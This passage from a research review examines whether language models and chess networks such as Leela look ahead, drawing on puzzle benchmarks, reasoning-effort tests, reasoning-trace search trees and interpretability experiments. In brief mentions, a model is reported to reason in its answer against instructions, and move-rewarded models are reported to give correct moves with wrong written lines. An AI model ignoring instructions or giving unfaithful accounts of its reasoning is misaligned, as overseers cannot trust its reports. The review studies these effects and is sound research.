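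The strategic notes cover material, piece activity, pawn structure, space and king safety. The tactical notes describe patterns such as pins, forks and skewers, and give a short sequence of moves. According to *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, the dataset has four parts, in which the candidate moves come with no notes, strategic notes, tactical notes or both. The part with only strategic notes is much larger than the two parts with tactical notes.

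Comparing these parts cannot show whether a model plays better in tactical or strategic positions, because the model receives different help in each. A tactical note can reveal much of the answer by stating what a move wins, while a strategic note may mention only that a piece becomes more active. MATE's sequences are also too short to show how accuracy changes as tactics get deeper.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used MATE puzzles, which ask for a choice between two moves, as a diagnostic test. Every language model it tested did poorly, although choosing between two moves should be easier than finding one among 30. The same models also did poorly when they had to give the position after one to five moves, so a weak grasp of how moves change the board could explain both failures.

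### Better puzzle scores and play from standard openings

Lesort and colleagues also tested models outside puzzles by letting them play up to ten moves against Stockfish from ten starting points (the initial position with each color and eight common openings). They compared the basic prompt with the prompt that had worked best on puzzles, and ran each combination three times, for 30 short games. The table gives regret in centipawns, and the arrows show the change from the basic prompt to the puzzle-optimized one.

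| Model | Median regret | Mean regret | Games lost by checkmate (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (basic prompt only) | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 8 → 8 | 56 → 53 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47 → 33 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 71 → 48 | 7,094 → 7,030 | 14 → 9 |

None of the three models had a statistically significant reduction in mean regret. Flash Lite's result is the most useful because its puzzle accuracy had risen by more than seven points, yet its typical move in play was no better. The optimized prompts had raised DeepSeek's and Qwen's puzzle scores by only about two points, so there was little improvement to carry over to play.

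The test could also have missed a real benefit for DeepSeek and Qwen, because a few disastrous moves dominate their mean regret. If allowing a forced mate adds about 100,000 centipawns of regret, Qwen's mean of 7,094 corresponds to one such move in every 14. Moves this rare and this bad make the mean vary greatly from run to run, and Qwen's standard deviation with the basic prompt was 2,723 over three runs. Both models lost fewer games by checkmate with the new prompts, 15 in total instead of 23, but a difference of that size could be chance.

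The games show the same contrast between first moves in puzzles and in ordinary positions. Flash Lite's median regret was 8 centipawns in the games, compared with 1,059 on the long puzzles, although it wrote out no calculation in either test. Opening positions are familiar and an inexact move in them usually loses little, while in a puzzle every move but one is usually a serious mistake. The puzzle figure also includes penalties for illegal answers, which the game figure leaves out. The prompt wording also differed from that of Bhaskar and colleagues, because the basic prompt told models to "solve the chess puzzle" in positions that were not puzzles.

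Occasional mistakes add up over a full game. In Bhaskar and colleagues' ordinary positions, Luna played a mistake 26% of the time, Gemini 11% and QUEEN 3%. At those rates, Luna would make about 11 mistakes in a 40-move game, Gemini four and QUEEN one. The models that made fewer mistakes also had higher estimated ratings, at 1822 for Luna, 2201 for Gemini and 2697 for QUEEN, based on 32 games each. Gemini and QUEEN are almost 500 rating points apart, although their full-line scores on tactics differ by only two percentage points.

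### What a test of quiet positions would need

Some of the 1,000 ordinary positions probably contain tactics that one of the players missed, and in others one side may already be winning easily. The published scores combine all of these positions, so they cannot show how well models play when there is no tactic to find. ChessQA's judgment questions exclude forced mates but not other tactics. The games used by Lesort and colleagues begin in standard openings but may turn tactical within a few moves.

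A different experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues comes closest to isolating quiet positions. They collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had expected win rates within 3% of the best, and QUEEN and its Leela network chose different moves in 538 of them. This shows that QUEEN does not always copy the network's choice, but the experiment did not measure whether QUEEN's moves were good. Some of the positions may also not have been quiet, because a completely won or lost position can have five equally good moves too.

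Selecting only quiet positions with a single sound move would not solve the problem. When one move is better than all others by ten points of expected win rate, the others usually allow something concrete, such as the loss of a piece. A player needs tactics to see why those moves fail, even if the position looks quiet. Also, only about 40 of 1,000 ordinary positions would have a single good move by Feng and colleagues' criterion.

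MATE's two-move format could avoid this problem. A tester could build one set of pairs in which neither move allows a forced gain of material, using a deep engine search to establish which move is better. A second set would have the same differences in evaluation, but a tactic would cause them. Guessing would score 50% in both sets, and a model could not score higher just because a position has many acceptable moves. To detect a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy, the tester would need about 1,250 pairs of each kind. Grouping the tactical pairs by the ply at which the worse move fails would also show whether any accuracy advantage in quiet positions grows with the required depth.

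## What written reasoning adds

The models with the best puzzle scores reasoned in writing, which may have let them follow a line further than a single forward pass allows. Writing could also help without adding depth, by letting a model check where the pieces stand and compare more candidate moves. To separate these effects, researchers can make the same model write more and test whether the deep lines in its text change the move it plays.

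### More effort from the same model

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tests GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort on 1,500 positions, divided into three groups of 500 by familiarity. The first group consists of openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of master games. The second consists of positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side, none of which appear in that database. Positions in the third have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, so they resemble almost nothing in human play.

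GPT-5 received the position only as a FEN and had to give a move, followed by a justification of at most three sentences. Because the move came first, the justification could not help GPT-5 choose it, so any useful calculation had to happen in the reasoning before the answer. Stockfish then measured how many centipawns each move lost, with losses capped at 1,000 and illegal moves counted as 1,000. The arrows below show the change from minimal to moderate effort.

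| Positions | Legal answers (%) | Average loss, all answers | Average loss, legal answers only | Tokens per position at moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar openings | 97 → 100 | 56 → 9 | 26 → 9 | 3,426 |
| After random moves | 79 → 100 | 441 → 70 | 292 → 70 | 11,800 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 35 → 88 | 838 → 287 | 537 → 186 | 16,953 |

GPT-5 wrote each move in two notations, and the losses and legality rates in the table come from the one with the fuller published breakdown. In the other notation, which the main analysis uses, the extra reasoning effort cut the average loss by 77% on familiar openings, 85% after random moves and 65% on randomly placed pieces.

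Reasoning therefore helped in all three groups, with the largest gain in centipawns on the most unusual boards. GPT-5's legal moves on those boards were no better than random legal moves when it used minimal effort, but they lost about a third as many centipawns when it used moderate effort.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless interpret reasoning mainly as an amplifier of memorized knowledge, partly because they calculate that each 1,000 tokens reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% on familiar openings but by only 3.8% on unfamiliar boards of randomly placed pieces. They divide the total percentage reduction by the number of tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage because a loss cannot fall by more than 100%. GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens for each board of randomly placed pieces, so even perfect play would have reduced the loss by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In centipawns, the table shows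 a larger reduction on randomly placed pieces, about 33 per 1,000 tokens, than on familiar openings, about 13.

The paper also reports that reasoning widened the relative gap between randomly placed pieces and familiar openings. The average loss on random boards was 16 times the loss on familiar openings at minimal effort and 25 times at moderate effort. Among legal answers alone, however, the ratio in the table is about 20 at both levels. This comparison is rough because GPT-5 answered legally on many more of the random boards at moderate effort, and the additional boards may be harder. Still, it gives no sign that reasoning improves the choice among legal moves less on unfamiliar boards than on familiar ones.

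Much of the improvement has little to do with calculating further ahead. The side to move is in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the openings. At moderate effort, GPT-5 still gave illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check, but in only 0.9% of the others. Recognizing a check and whether a move ends it requires looking no further than that move.

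One published example shows the difference between reading the board and calculating. White is in check and should step away with the king, after which Black cannot stop a pawn from promoting. At minimal effort, GPT-5 proposed a knight move that illegally left the king in check. At moderate effort, it responded to the check with a legal capture, but Black's immediate queen check stops the promotion, and the capture lost 992 centipawns. With longer reasoning, the model found a legal move but missed or misjudged Black's reply.

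A low reasoning setting does not always prevent written calculation. Pleiss and colleagues switched off extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.6 and limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. On 40% of the boards with randomly placed pieces, Claude hit that limit after starting to reason in the answer itself, against the instructions. Testers who want to compare results with and without written reasoning therefore have to check the output as well as the setting.

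### Effort in whole games

Full games give a similar result. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could request the current board and a list of legal moves before moving. Raising the effort setting from low to medium improved the results of o1, o3, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini by up to 15%, and raising it from low to high improved them by up to 20%.

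Kolasani and colleagues also report that o4-mini's share of blunders (moves that lower the estimated winning chances by at least 30 percentage points) fell from 11.2% at low effort to 4.2% at medium effort, while the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. A random opponent leaves many pieces undefended, so a player can improve this much just by noticing more captures and threats. The positions also differed between the two effort settings because they came from separate games.

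Part of the benefit of written reasoning may come from handling the test better. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% in the standard setup and 96.7% when Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move.

Running several copies of a model helped less. In games against a weak chess engine, three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort made proposals at each step, and another copy at medium effort gave the final answer. The setup with three copies did slightly better than one medium-effort model alone, and the setup with five did slightly worse. There were few games, but the results suggest that extra proposals are of limited use if the model choosing between them cannot tell which is best.

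### The missing depth experiment

In the puzzle tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote about 13 times as much as GPT-5-chat. GPT-5-chat found the correct first move in 52% of beginner puzzles, 39% of intermediate, 27% of advanced and 18% of expert puzzles. GPT-5's lead shrank from 43 percentage points on the beginner puzzles to 13 on the expert ones. If writing helped mainly by deepening calculation, the lead would more likely have grown with difficulty.

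That inference is weak because these are different models and the levels measure difficulty rather than depth. More text also does not guarantee better answers on hard puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 at the expert level with about a quarter as many tokens.

A brief literature search found no chess experiment that gives one model the same puzzles at several levels of reasoning effort and compares the gains at each required depth. If writing extends look-ahead, such an experiment should show the largest gain on puzzles just beyond the depth that the model manages without writing. If writing mainly helps the model read the board, accuracy on mates in one should rise too. Supplying a full list of pieces and legal moves at every effort level would reduce the gain from better board reading. The groups of puzzles at different depths would also need matching puzzle ratings.

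### Search trees in four-in-a-row

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, provides more detailed evidence about how models use their written lines. The researchers studied four-in-a-row instead of chess because models have seen so much chess in training that they might answer from memory. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 grid, and the first to line up four pieces wins.

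In a tournament, 27 models played each other, and the analysis covers the 14 whose complete reasoning was available. (GPT-OSS-120B counts as two of the 14 because it played at two effort levels.) This gave 9,696 reasoning traces, each being the text a model wrote before a move. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, which records the candidate moves the model named, the replies it considered to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. A human annotator also built trees for 140 of the traces, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the annotator's in 98.6% of them.

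Most trees were shallow. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. At a depth of 1.00, a model lists its own candidate moves but none of the opponent's replies. An earlier study of people playing the same game inferred a depth of 4 to 6 plies, with stronger players looking further ahead.

These figures were measured differently. Chen and colleagues counted only moves that the models wrote out, while the researchers who studied people estimated the players' unseen thinking from their moves. Nobody knows how far ahead a person's written notes would go in this game, or how many plies a language model considers in a forward pass without writing them down. The safer conclusion is that the models rarely write long lines.

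Models that searched more won more often, so Chen and colleagues asked whether breadth (the number of first moves a model considered) or depth (the furthest ply it reached) mattered. In a regression that predicted win rate from both, the coefficient was 0.075 for breadth (p = 0.0025) and −0.015 for depth (p = 0.82). The p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no relationship.

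Breadth predicted success, and depth added nothing detectable to the prediction. But 14 data points are too few to separate reliably two measures that rise together, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit from depth. The only comparison within a single model is between GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort. It built larger trees and won more games at high effort, so effort helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from breadth, depth or more careful reading of the board.

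### Whether the deeper moves predict the choice

Chen and colleagues next tried to predict each move from its tree. They scored positions with a formula that counts features such as central pieces, two in a row and three in a row, then compared different rules for choosing a move from those scores. A *myopic* rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. A *full-tree* rule starts from the ends of the written lines and works backward, assuming that each player picks their best move.

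Here is a small invented tree with two candidates. Higher scores are better for the model that is choosing.

| Candidate | Score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 or 2 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A looks better at first, but the opponent has a strong reply that lowers A's score to −2. The myopic rule therefore ranks A higher, while the full-tree rule ranks B higher. Chen and colleagues convert values into probabilities by raising *e* to each value and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In this tree, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88% and the full-tree rule gives it 12%. If a model writes this tree and then plays A, the myopic rule has predicted the move much better.

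The myopic rule predicted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. Chen and colleagues also fitted an intermediate rule, in which a number γ sets the weight of the deeper positions, from 0 (the myopic rule) to 1 (the full-tree rule). The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model.

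With a more general scoring formula, γ was zero for ten models but 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, A would be worth 3 − 5γ and B 1 − γ, so a γ of 0.44 would reduce the probability of choosing A from 88% to 56%. Some models may therefore give real weight to the replies they write, although the myopic rule still predicted their moves better than the full-tree rule.

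The full-tree rule may be at a disadvantage because the trees contain few replies. In the 140 hand-made trees, the annotator recorded 800 candidate moves and only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no written reply. The rule scores a candidate without a reply right after the model's own move, when it looks best, but scores a candidate with a reply after the opponent has answered. If models analyze their favorite move most, the rule will tend to score the move they go on to play too low. The scoring formula adjusts for whose turn it is, but this can correct only part of the problem.

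It is also easy to do well at four-in-a-row by scoring only the position right after a move. An open line of three pieces threatens to win on the next turn, so counting these lines already takes later moves into account. The models that won more often gave more weight to the opponent's threats when choosing moves. Looking only one move ahead could do more harm in chess, where sacrifices like the queen offer in the Anderssen position bring an advantage only later. Chess models may therefore have more reason to use the longer move sequences they consider.

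### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models to test whether the text influences the move, which a good prediction does not prove. They cut selected paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model and made it answer within 64 new tokens. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not copy them. Removing only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

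The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted text about one candidate. Each cell lists the three models' results in the same order.

| Text about the candidate that remained | Chosen candidate: move changed (%) | Largest rejected candidate: move changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Paragraphs naming only the model's own first moves | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
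| Those, plus paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Deleting everything about the chosen move from the written reasoning often changed the answer, so the reasoning does influence the choice. Restoring only the shallowest paragraphs, without the longer lines, brought back the original move almost every time. This supports the myopic account without relying on a scoring formula.

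Even without any of the discussion of the chosen move, however, the models picked it again in 40% to 68% of turns, so they did not depend entirely on this text. They still had the board and the survey of threats from the start of their reasoning, and either may have been enough to produce the same move.

The deletions also don't show whether the content of the shallow paragraphs depended on deeper calculation. Suppose a model writes that it is considering a certain cell, follows a line for five plies, and then writes that the cell is a strong choice. The first and last statements name only the first move, so the first restoration brings both back. The five-ply line stays deleted, but it may have determined the conclusion when the model first wrote it. With that conclusion restored, the model could use it without needing the line.

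The experiment therefore shows that a model can usually repeat its choice without the deep lines, but not that it would have made the same choice if it had never written them. A stronger test would remove the verdict as well, change a move deep in the line so that the line appears to fail, and let the model continue reasoning from there.

The findings are also limited to models whose full reasoning is available. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models played in the tournament, but Chen and colleagues could not build trees for them because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning. These include some of the models with the strongest puzzle results, and they might write longer lines in their complete traces or use those lines differently.

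### Right moves with wrong lines

In chess, a tester can check the written line itself against an engine. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They first trained both on 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three candidate moves and states, among other things, what the move captures, the likely continuation and the resulting chance of winning. The fixed format lets a program extract every claim and compare it with Stockfish's analysis.

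Kim and colleagues then trained the models further on Lichess puzzles with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. One version of the training rewarded only a properly formatted answer and a good move. The other, which they call verifiable process supervision, also rewarded correct claims in the analysis.

Three measures apply to positions that the models had not trained on. Continuation overlap is the share of written follow-up moves that match Stockfish's principal variation. Self-consistency is the share of positions in which the model plays the candidate move to which it gave the highest chance of winning. Win-rate error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's and Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning.

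| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Continuation overlap (%) | Self-consistency (%) | Win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, artificial analyses only | 21.2 | 32.3 | 96.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen, then rewards for moves | 53.4 | 18.3 | 72.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, then rewards for moves and claims | 53.6 | 37.6 | 97.8 | 21.8 |
| Llama, artificial analyses only | 21.5 | 34.1 | 97.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama, then rewards for moves | 54.1 | 33.0 | 31.2 | 73.2 |
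| Llama, then rewards for moves and claims | 54.5 | 36.2 | 98.5 | 28.6 |

With rewards for moves alone, Qwen found more than twice as many best moves as before, while its continuations got worse. Llama's continuations hardly changed, but its final moves stopped agreeing with its own ratings. In at least 22.9% of positions, Llama must have played the best move without having rated it highest, because it found the best move in 54.1% of positions and was self-consistent in only 31.2%. (Some of these answers may have contained no usable rating at all.)

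The overlap figures do not show how often a model gave the right move but a wrong line. They average over all the candidate moves a model discussed, including ones it did not play, and a missing line scores zero. A sound continuation that differs from Stockfish's also counts as a mismatch. In one published example, however, the version of the model trained with rewards for moves alone gave the correct move in a mate-in-one position while writing of a "forced checkmate in 10".

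Rewarding correct claims improved Qwen's written analysis but barely changed its choice of move. The overlap between its lines and Stockfish's rose from 18.3% to 37.6%, while its share of best moves rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Qwen may not have been choosing its moves by following those lines, since better lines should then have led to better choices. The improved lines may also have been too unreliable to help, because they still matched Stockfish on well under half of their moves.

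Continuations were also the hardest part of the analysis to learn. Their score rose slowly, and they ended up with the largest weight of the seven kinds of claims, because the training method gives more weight to claims that a model still gets wrong. The reward also put less weight on later moves, giving 40% of the credit for each line to the first follow-up ply and 10% to the fourth. In tactics, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed about four in five of their sound first moves with a sound line, so larger models can do better.

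Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rewarding only its moves and using different output limits. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often listed one legal move after another without analyzing them. With a limit of 1,024, it settled on answers of about 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy. With the 2,048-token limit, answers of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, while those of more than 1,024 tokens were right only 27% of the time. Harder positions probably led to longer answers, so the length itself may not have caused the errors.

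The automatic checks could also support the stronger deletion test in chess. A tester could take puzzles of known required depth, find a correct line in a model's reasoning and replace one of the opponent's replies with a move that seems to refute the line. The tester would then delete everything the model wrote after that reply and let the model continue. A model that relies on the line should either reconsider its first move or notice that the inserted reply does not work. Repeating the test with the change at the second, fourth and sixth ply would show how deep into the written line the model's choice of move still depends on the analysis.

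## Evidence of future moves inside chess networks

Puzzle scores don't show whether a network calculated a line or recognized a familiar setup, or whether it found the right line but chose another move. Researchers with access to a network's internal values can learn more by disturbing the values connected with a later move and checking whether the first move changes, much as a tester could alter one reply in a model's written reasoning.

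### Probes, patching and ablation

Each layer of a network turns one set of numbers, called activations, into the next. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as a future move, from the activations. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from a run on one position into a run on another and measure how much the output changes. In *ablation*, they set part of the network's computation to zero and measure the effect.

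A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which studies networks that plan routes, therefore combines probes with patching, as the main chess studies do.

### Signs of the third ply

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work with a Leela network older than BT4. Like BT4, it is a chess engine's network rather than a language model, and Jenner and colleagues also ran it without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations of the piece's starting and destination squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store later moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

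The paper uses "move" to mean a ply (one player's turn), so its "3rd move" is the solver's second move, after one reply by the opponent. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should influence its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't arrive there until the third ply.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a tiny chess network to remove easily guessed ones. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each solver move a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was predictable. (Two later studies using the method list stricter limits for the tiny network, 5% for the solver and 70% for the reply.) About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. The results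 therefore apply to hard puzzles that Leela solves and do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

For the patching test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn. They chose changes that ruined the solution in Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the tiny network's output, so the reason the solution failed was unlikely to be obvious. They then copied activations from the changed board's run into the original board's run, one square at a time.

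At layer 10, patching the square where the piece lands on the third ply lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50% to 37%.

The second line of evidence comes from attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third-ply destination to the first-move destination. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. In puzzles whose line continued past the third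 ply, the researchers blocked information leaving the third-ply destination through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the square where the solver's second move will land. Given the destination of the first move, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights. That copy also receives the whole board, so the probe's success depends on something the network learned in training.

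A trained chess network probably represents simple facts, such as which squares each piece attacks. A probe trained on thousands of puzzles might combine these facts to predict a future move that the network itself doesn't represent. The patching and ablation results are stronger evidence because they show that the information on the third-ply square affects the first move.

### As far as the seventh ply

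Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh "moves" in the same network. These "moves" are also plies, counting the move about to be played as the first. A mate in four is seven plies long.

The effects weaken for moves further ahead. Patching the fifth-ply destination had a noticeable effect in most types of five-ply puzzle, while patching the seventh-ply destination had a small effect. A probe for the seventh ply did only slightly better than its random-network control. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

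That limit is uncertain. Cruz had about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles, a tenth as many as for shorter lines, and split them into types, some with little more than 50 examples. A probe trained on less data may miss information that is there. Later moves are also harder to predict because any earlier deviation changes them. If each solver move were 92% predictable from the one before, accuracy would fall to 85% at the fifth ply and 78% at the seventh. The actual decline seems steeper, but the smaller dataset could account for some of it.

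The seventh ply may also be unnecessary for choosing the first move. If a player has won back more material than they sacrificed by the fifth ply, those five plies are enough to justify the first move. Testing the limit would require puzzles in which the choice between two first moves depends on the seventh ply, like the twin positions described earlier. The newer BT4 network solved most mates in five, where mate comes on the ninth ply. Either it looks further ahead than the older network, or it can choose the first move of such a mate without representing the whole line.

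The effects also vary in strength with the type of line. They are strongest when the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver just moved to, usually capturing the piece, and the solver then moves somewhere else. They are weakest when the solver's next move lands on the same square as the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. This ordering held at the third and fifth plies and partly at the seventh, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. Because the effects vary by type of line, the average effect at a given ply depends on the mix of puzzles.

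Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the activations at their destination squares had little direct effect on the choice of first move. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second ply and suggested that the replies may be obvious. They also pointed out that hiding the opponent's best reply should not lower the network's rating of the first move.

### Two lines at once

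Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network follows one promising line, not whether it searches, which means comparing several lines. To look for search, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move began a different three-ply line, and neither line ended in mate.

Patching the third-ply destination of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers the longer-term consequences of both moves. The result suggests that the network holds information about two continuations, but it may compare them in a very simple way. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so making one of two leading moves less likely tends to make the other more likely. The layer-12 head also seemed to carry information separately within each line. The network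 might therefore score each move on its own and compare only the final scores.

The evidence is also limited, because the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single good line and the four published groups contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

### Correct moves that later layers override

The tests so far used puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela's failures by reading out a move from every layer. For each layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and passed that layer's activations to the part of the network that chooses the move. In many puzzles, the correct first move ranked highest at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

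In one puzzle that requires a rook sacrifice, the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 88% at layer 10 but only 12% in the final output, where two safer rook moves ranked higher. Sacrifices occur in 87% of these "forgotten" puzzles, which the network solves at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. In 68% of them, the final choice was a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues used a filter much like the earlier one, then repeated the patching, ablation and probe tests on both groups of puzzles. The patching and ablation results followed the same pattern in both groups, with somewhat smaller effects in the forgotten group. The table shows the probe results and the network's estimates of the solver's winning chances.

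| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third ply (%) | 90 | 79 |
| Average estimated chance of winning, puzzle position (%) | 63.0 | 21.6 |
| Average estimated chance of winning, after the correct first move (%) | 88.6 | 75.6 |

An earlier layer could also rank the right move first by luck. The early and middle layers tend to favor aggressive moves, and about 77% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are checks and 78% are captures. Counting a puzzle as forgotten if any earlier layer was right adds many chances for a lucky match.

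Ablation results show that information about the third ply helped produce many of the discarded solutions, so luck does not fully explain them. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting one layer-12 attention head's connection from the third-ply destination to the first-move destination removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. When they also cut the matching connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a comparable control. The true share of solutions that depended on third-ply information may be higher, because the information can also take other routes through the network.

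The researchers attribute the final change of move to a learned preference for safety. Late layers increasingly favor moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins. To test this explanation, they adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

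The same adjustment raised the network's score on 10,000 ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set, but also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bolder play evidently helps with puzzles in general, so a recovered puzzle isn't proof that the network had already found the solution. The much higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles still fits the safety explanation.

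Another reason for doubt is that, before the first move, the network gives the solver an average winning chance of only 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, much as it did in many composed problems. Sandmann and colleagues argue that this estimate reflects all the moves the network might play. The network gives the correct move an average probability of 17%, so even a clear win after that move raises the estimate only a little. If they are right, part of the correct line can influence the network even when neither its chosen move nor its winning estimate shows the win.

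A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the network failed to look far enough ahead. If long puzzles contain more sacrifices than short ones, a preference for safe moves could lower accuracy on them even if look-ahead stayed the same. When BT4 chose the wrong move, its second choice was usually the solution, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

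The analyst who tested Leela on composed problems doubts that these experiments show look-ahead. He thinks the network may instead recognize patterns that span several moves. It could have learned that the knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the black king is on h8, White's queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more examples it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the rook's check.

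A network that used this pattern would still have to compute whether the rook can safely reach h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt its choice of the knight move, and a probe could predict that the rook will land there, just as if the network were looking ahead.

The two explanations imply different moves when a position contains an exception to the pattern that the network never saw in training. Suppose no training position contained a bishop that could block this mate. A network that works out the position after the rook move could still find the block from how bishops move, while one that relied on the stored pattern would play the sacrifice and lose a knight.

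One of the researchers behind the original study replied that there is no sharp boundary between pattern matching and search. A network's pattern might apply only to those exact squares, or also to their mirror image, or to any position in which a pawn cannot safely recapture. The most general case is a search that works in any position. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns, but saw the attention heads as evidence of mechanisms that serve many positions. Cruz also accepts that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

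The experiments show that information tied to a later move affects the network's choice. This counts against the simplest kind of recognition, in which the network plays a sacrifice because of how the first move looks. The piece-movement heads also suggest that the network builds its patterns from reusable parts. But none of the experiments tested exceptions that were rare or absent in training, where the two explanations make different predictions.

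The dispute also affects whether it makes sense to measure a network's horizon in plies. General look-ahead should reach about equally far in familiar and unfamiliar positions of similar complexity. A network that relied on patterns might find a common type of nine-ply mate but miss an unusual three-ply one.

The analyst proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one type of mate left out of the prediction examples but kept in the move examples. If the network could still predict that type of mate, it would probably be using its knowledge of moves to look ahead. The researcher expected the network to predict a narrow type of mate even if it did not look ahead, because both tasks would share most of the network. A simpler test would use pairs of positions that differ by one blocking piece, sorted by how often that kind of block occurs in the training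 data. If accuracy were lower for rare blocks at the same required depth, that would favor the explanation that the network relies on familiar patterns.

### Why language models need their own tests

Future moves are unusually easy to locate in Leela because every square has its own activations. A FEN doesn't give a language model separate activations for each square. In the Anderssen position, White's queen lands on f6 on the third ply. That row is written in the FEN as n2B4, where the 4 stands for four empty squares, including f6. A researcher who wanted to patch f6 would first have to find where the model represents that square, if anywhere.

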